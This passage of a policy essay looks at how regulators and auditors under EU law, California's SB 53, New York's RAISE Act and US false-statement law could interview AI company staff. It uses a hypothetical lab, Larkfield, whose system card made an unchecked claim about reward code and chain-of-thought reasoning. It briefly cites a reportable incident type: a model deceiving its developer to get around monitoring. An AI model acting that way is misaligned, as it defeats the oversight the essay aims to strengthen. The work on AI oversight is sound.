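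Larkfield could raise the same objection, since all training happens before release. But the Commission would be asking about a model that Larkfield has since put on the market and described in a system card, so the Commission's case for an answer seems stronger than in a dispute about an unreleased model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers what developers tell both the public and the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

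According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary posted on LessWrong, the ban doesn't apply to statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Larkfield would have to meet both conditions. If the head of training sincerely believed the word "never" but nobody had looked at the reward code, the sentence was made in good faith but was perhaps not reasonable. The answers to "Who asked you whether the sentence was true, and what did you check?" would then be legal evidence as well as useful for comparison.

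Larkfield could also argue that its sentence described a training method, not a catastrophic risk. The attorney general might reply that evaluators read the chain of thought to look for dangerous intentions, so a false statement about it misleads people about how Larkfield manages such risks. No court has settled what the ban covers.

The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that lawmakers added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company of Larkfield's size takes in $1 million in less than three hours, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included third-party audits, which the final law leaves out.

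Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report serious incidents, which according to Mayer Brown (2025) include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An official could compare such a report with a system card that describes the monitoring as reliable. But the company writes both documents, and SB 53 doesn't let the official question the people who drafted them.

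Penalties for false statements may also lead companies to say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* debated this, and one argued that the penalty does more good than harm if the law forces companies to discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail. That is a good answer for statements the law requires, but Larkfield may have volunteered its sentence about the chain of thought, so its lawyers could delete it or restore "to our knowledge". Restoring those words would be an improvement if nobody had checked the claim, but deleting the sentence would leave overseers with nothing to test.

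#### Who gets whistleblower protection

SB 53 requires large developers to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. It protects employees from retaliation only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so a Larkfield engineer who writes reward code might not qualify. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, although contractors build training environments and may be the first to notice reasoning in the wrong place.

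An employee's protection also depends on whom they tell. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention private auditors. An engineer who shows the incident ticket to an auditor Larkfield hired could therefore have less protection than one who sends it to the state. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it too mainly protects reports to public bodies or within the company.

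EU law is broader. Its whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, can protect contractors and former workers as well as employees.

#### New York's law from January 2027

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Its ban on misleading statements resembles California's. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the ban covered only false statements that a developer made "knowingly". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions no such limit in its summary of the amended ban. If a court finds that the limit is gone, the attorney general would not have to prove what a manager knew.

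New York's law differs from California's mainly by creating an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this office must also let developers and the public report serious incidents. If its powers reach that far, the office could require developers to record who checked each important safety claim, so that officials would at least know whom to question.

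### Lying to a federal official

Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even when not under oath. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, but it doesn't require anyone to answer. An engineer who honestly doesn't know that the reward code received the reasoning commits no crime by denying it.

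The Supreme Court case *Brogan v. United States* (1998) shows how this law applies when investigators ask a question before revealing their evidence. Federal agents visited a former union official at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a particular company. He said no. They then told him they had found company records showing the opposite. The Court upheld his conviction, ruling that even a simple denial can be a criminal false statement.

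The agents had followed the same order as SUE, first obtaining records, then asking a question and then disclosing the evidence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but worried that the law allows officials to create crimes by asking questions they can already answer. SUE gives people a chance to explain a contradiction, but under section 1001 a later correction doesn't cancel an earlier lie. A federal overseer should therefore warn interviewees about the law before asking anything. If the overseer also promises them five days to correct their answers, prosecutors need to agree to respect it.

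Section 1001 would usually not apply if an engineer lied to METR or to an auditor Larkfield was paying. It could apply if Larkfield knowingly sent the same false answer to a federal agency. The sentence in the system card is harder to classify because Larkfield wrote it for the public, not for a government investigation.

### Promised auditors and draft laws

Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is also to set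 minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to have independent board members meet to review compliance.

The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor passage in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments with deadlines also give auditors no right to interview staff or choose whom they interview, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that reads only what the company sends.

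The contracts with these auditors will therefore matter more than the deadlines. The companies will hire their own auditors, and factory auditors hired this way reported fewer violations. An auditor should secure the right to choose its interviewees before signing, because it will have less bargaining power afterward. The accord could still have some indirect legal force, because an executive who knowingly lied to federal officials about keeping a voluntary promise could violate section 1001.

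Congress is considering stronger measures, none of which is law. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported on three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft named the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

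The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at Larkfield could ask an engineer about strange rewards on the day they appeared, before anyone had written a system card or called a lawyer. Those early answers would be especially useful for later comparison. But the evaluators would be federal officials, so a knowing lie to them might be a crime, even in casual conversation. Engineers might therefore refuse to talk to them without a lawyer. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

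### What affects employees' answers

An overseer with the right to question employees may still not get independent or candid answers. Employees have jobs, shares and perhaps legal risks to consider, and their interests may differ from the company's.

#### Lawyers and privilege

Larkfield's lawyers represent the company, not the employees being interviewed. If one of them sits in on all five interviews, they will hear every question and could prepare the later interviewees, making their answers less independent. An engineer may also hesitate to say that a manager ignored a warning while the company's lawyer takes notes.

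The conflict is worse if someone may be to blame. The engineer who wrote the incident ticket has a good defence, "I reported it in March", but Larkfield may prefer to say that nobody senior understood the fault. One lawyer can't properly argue both. It would be fairer if Larkfield paid for separate lawyers and let the employees choose them. But separate lawyers can still agree to share information, so the overseer should ask them not to discuss the questions with each other until after the last interview.

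In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential conversations in which a company's employees help its lawyers give it legal advice. The Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that this protection covers junior employees but not the underlying facts. An engineer can't refuse to say what the reward code received just because they already told a lawyer. But the overseer usually can't see the lawyer's notes, which may contain the engineer's earliest account.

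Larkfield, not the engineer, controls that privilege, so it could give the notes to the government in the hope of a lower penalty, even if they incriminated the engineer. Company lawyers normally warn employees about this before asking questions. The warning is fair, but it may make employees more guarded from the first conversation on.

EU law protects fewer conversations. In a 2010 competition case involving Akzo Nobel, the Court of Justice ruled that privilege did not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, an official might be able to read what Larkfield's legal department wrote about the system card. Larkfield would then have a reason to send sensitive questions to an outside law firm.

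#### Silence

In the United States, people can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but companies have no such right. Under EU competition law, a company must answer factual questions but needn't admit that it broke the law. An overseer shouldn't treat a refusal as a confession, because a careful lawyer may tell everyone to stay silent, including those with nothing to hide.

Silence reduces what the overseer learns. With the earlier figures, five answers without a contradiction lowered the chance that Larkfield's claim was false from 10% to 2.4%. If two of the five people refuse to answer and their refusals reveal nothing, three answers without a contradiction lower it only to 4.3%. An overseer who counted the refusals as answers that didn't contradict the claim would be too confident in it.

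#### Confidentiality, shares and retaliation

Former employees may know a great deal but fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. Until OpenAI changed its terms in 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Someone who faced such a choice might avoid an overseer or share only facts that were already public.

US securities rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the SEC, but they don't generally free someone to talk to a private auditor about training code. Larkfield could remove much of this problem with a one-page letter that names the overseer, permits current and former staff to answer its questions, and promises not to take away their shares for doing so. A company that refused to write the letter would limit the evidence for its own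 safety claim.

Fear of retaliation is harder to remove. A manager can punish an engineer who contradicts the system card without firing them, for example by denying them a promotion or assigning them a dull project, and the engineer would find it difficult to prove the reason. This fear affects current employees most, so their silence about a fault is weaker evidence that there was none.

Legal procedure can also expose a source. Under the Commission's rules, people who voluntarily supply documents accept that the Commission may later let the company under investigation see those documents. The Commission protects confidential information and can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but a potential source should know about this risk before handing anything over.

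### The case for compulsory interviews

If interviews are voluntary, the people who know about a fault can all decline. An overseer who hears good reports from five volunteers may never learn that the office-tasks team refused. Making interviews compulsory would prevent this, and could also protect people who want to talk, because they wouldn't have to explain to a manager why they volunteered.

US workplace safety law provides a precedent by allowing federal inspectors to question employees privately. A factory worker may know that a guard was missing from a machine, just as a Larkfield engineer may know that a filter was missing from reward code. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can often see the machine directly.

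Compelled answers may be more guarded, and this could cancel the benefit of hearing from more people. Suppose three engineers volunteer, and each has the usual 30% chance of contradicting a false claim. If none does, the chance that the claim is false falls from 10% to 4.3%. Now suppose the overseer compels all five engineers to attend, but their caution halves each one's chance of contradicting a false claim to 15%. If none does, the chance that the claim is false falls only to 6%.

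But if the volunteers know nothing about the reward code, their three answers would leave the probability at 10%, and the guarded interviews would be better. The overseer can often tell whether the volunteers know the code by comparing their names with those in its history. It would make sense to start with volunteers, then compel people who evidently worked on the relevant code but declined.

Companies might also cooperate less if informal answers could lead to fines. METR obtained a valuable correction from Anthropic by asking a follow-up question in a voluntary review. A company that expected a regulator to use such a correction against it might answer only through lawyers. But a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation when it becomes inconvenient, and may be more willing to cooperate if the alternative is a formal order. Nobody has tested which effect is larger at AI companies. A regulator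 could make fines less of a deterrent to cooperation by promising lower penalties for errors that a company corrects promptly, without waiting for someone else to find them.

Security is another concern. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, asked the Commission to strengthen companies' rights of defence and the protection of their models in its procedural rules. This is a serious objection to letting officials copy model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, but a weaker one to interviews. An engineer can explain where the software removes the reasoning without revealing how Larkfield designs its rewards, and the interviewer can leave any drawings in the company's building.

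The cost that worries me least on paper may be the worst for the people involved. 

Junior engineers' names appear throughout the code's history, while a manager who told them to wait may appear only in one reply on a ticket. Junior engineers are also less likely to have a lawyer and more likely to guess when they should say "I don't know." Under section 1001, they could face a criminal investigation over an answer about a file they last opened a year ago, even if it turns out to have been an honest mistake.

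A law could avoid much of this by placing the duty on the company. Larkfield would have to make anyone the overseer chose available for an interview during working hours, without a manager present. It would pay a penalty if it obstructed the interview or punished someone for a truthful answer. The engineers could still decline questions that might incriminate them, look up records before confirming a technical detail, and correct honest mistakes. Whoever approved the sentence in the system card would have to explain in person, not through lawyers, what they had checked.
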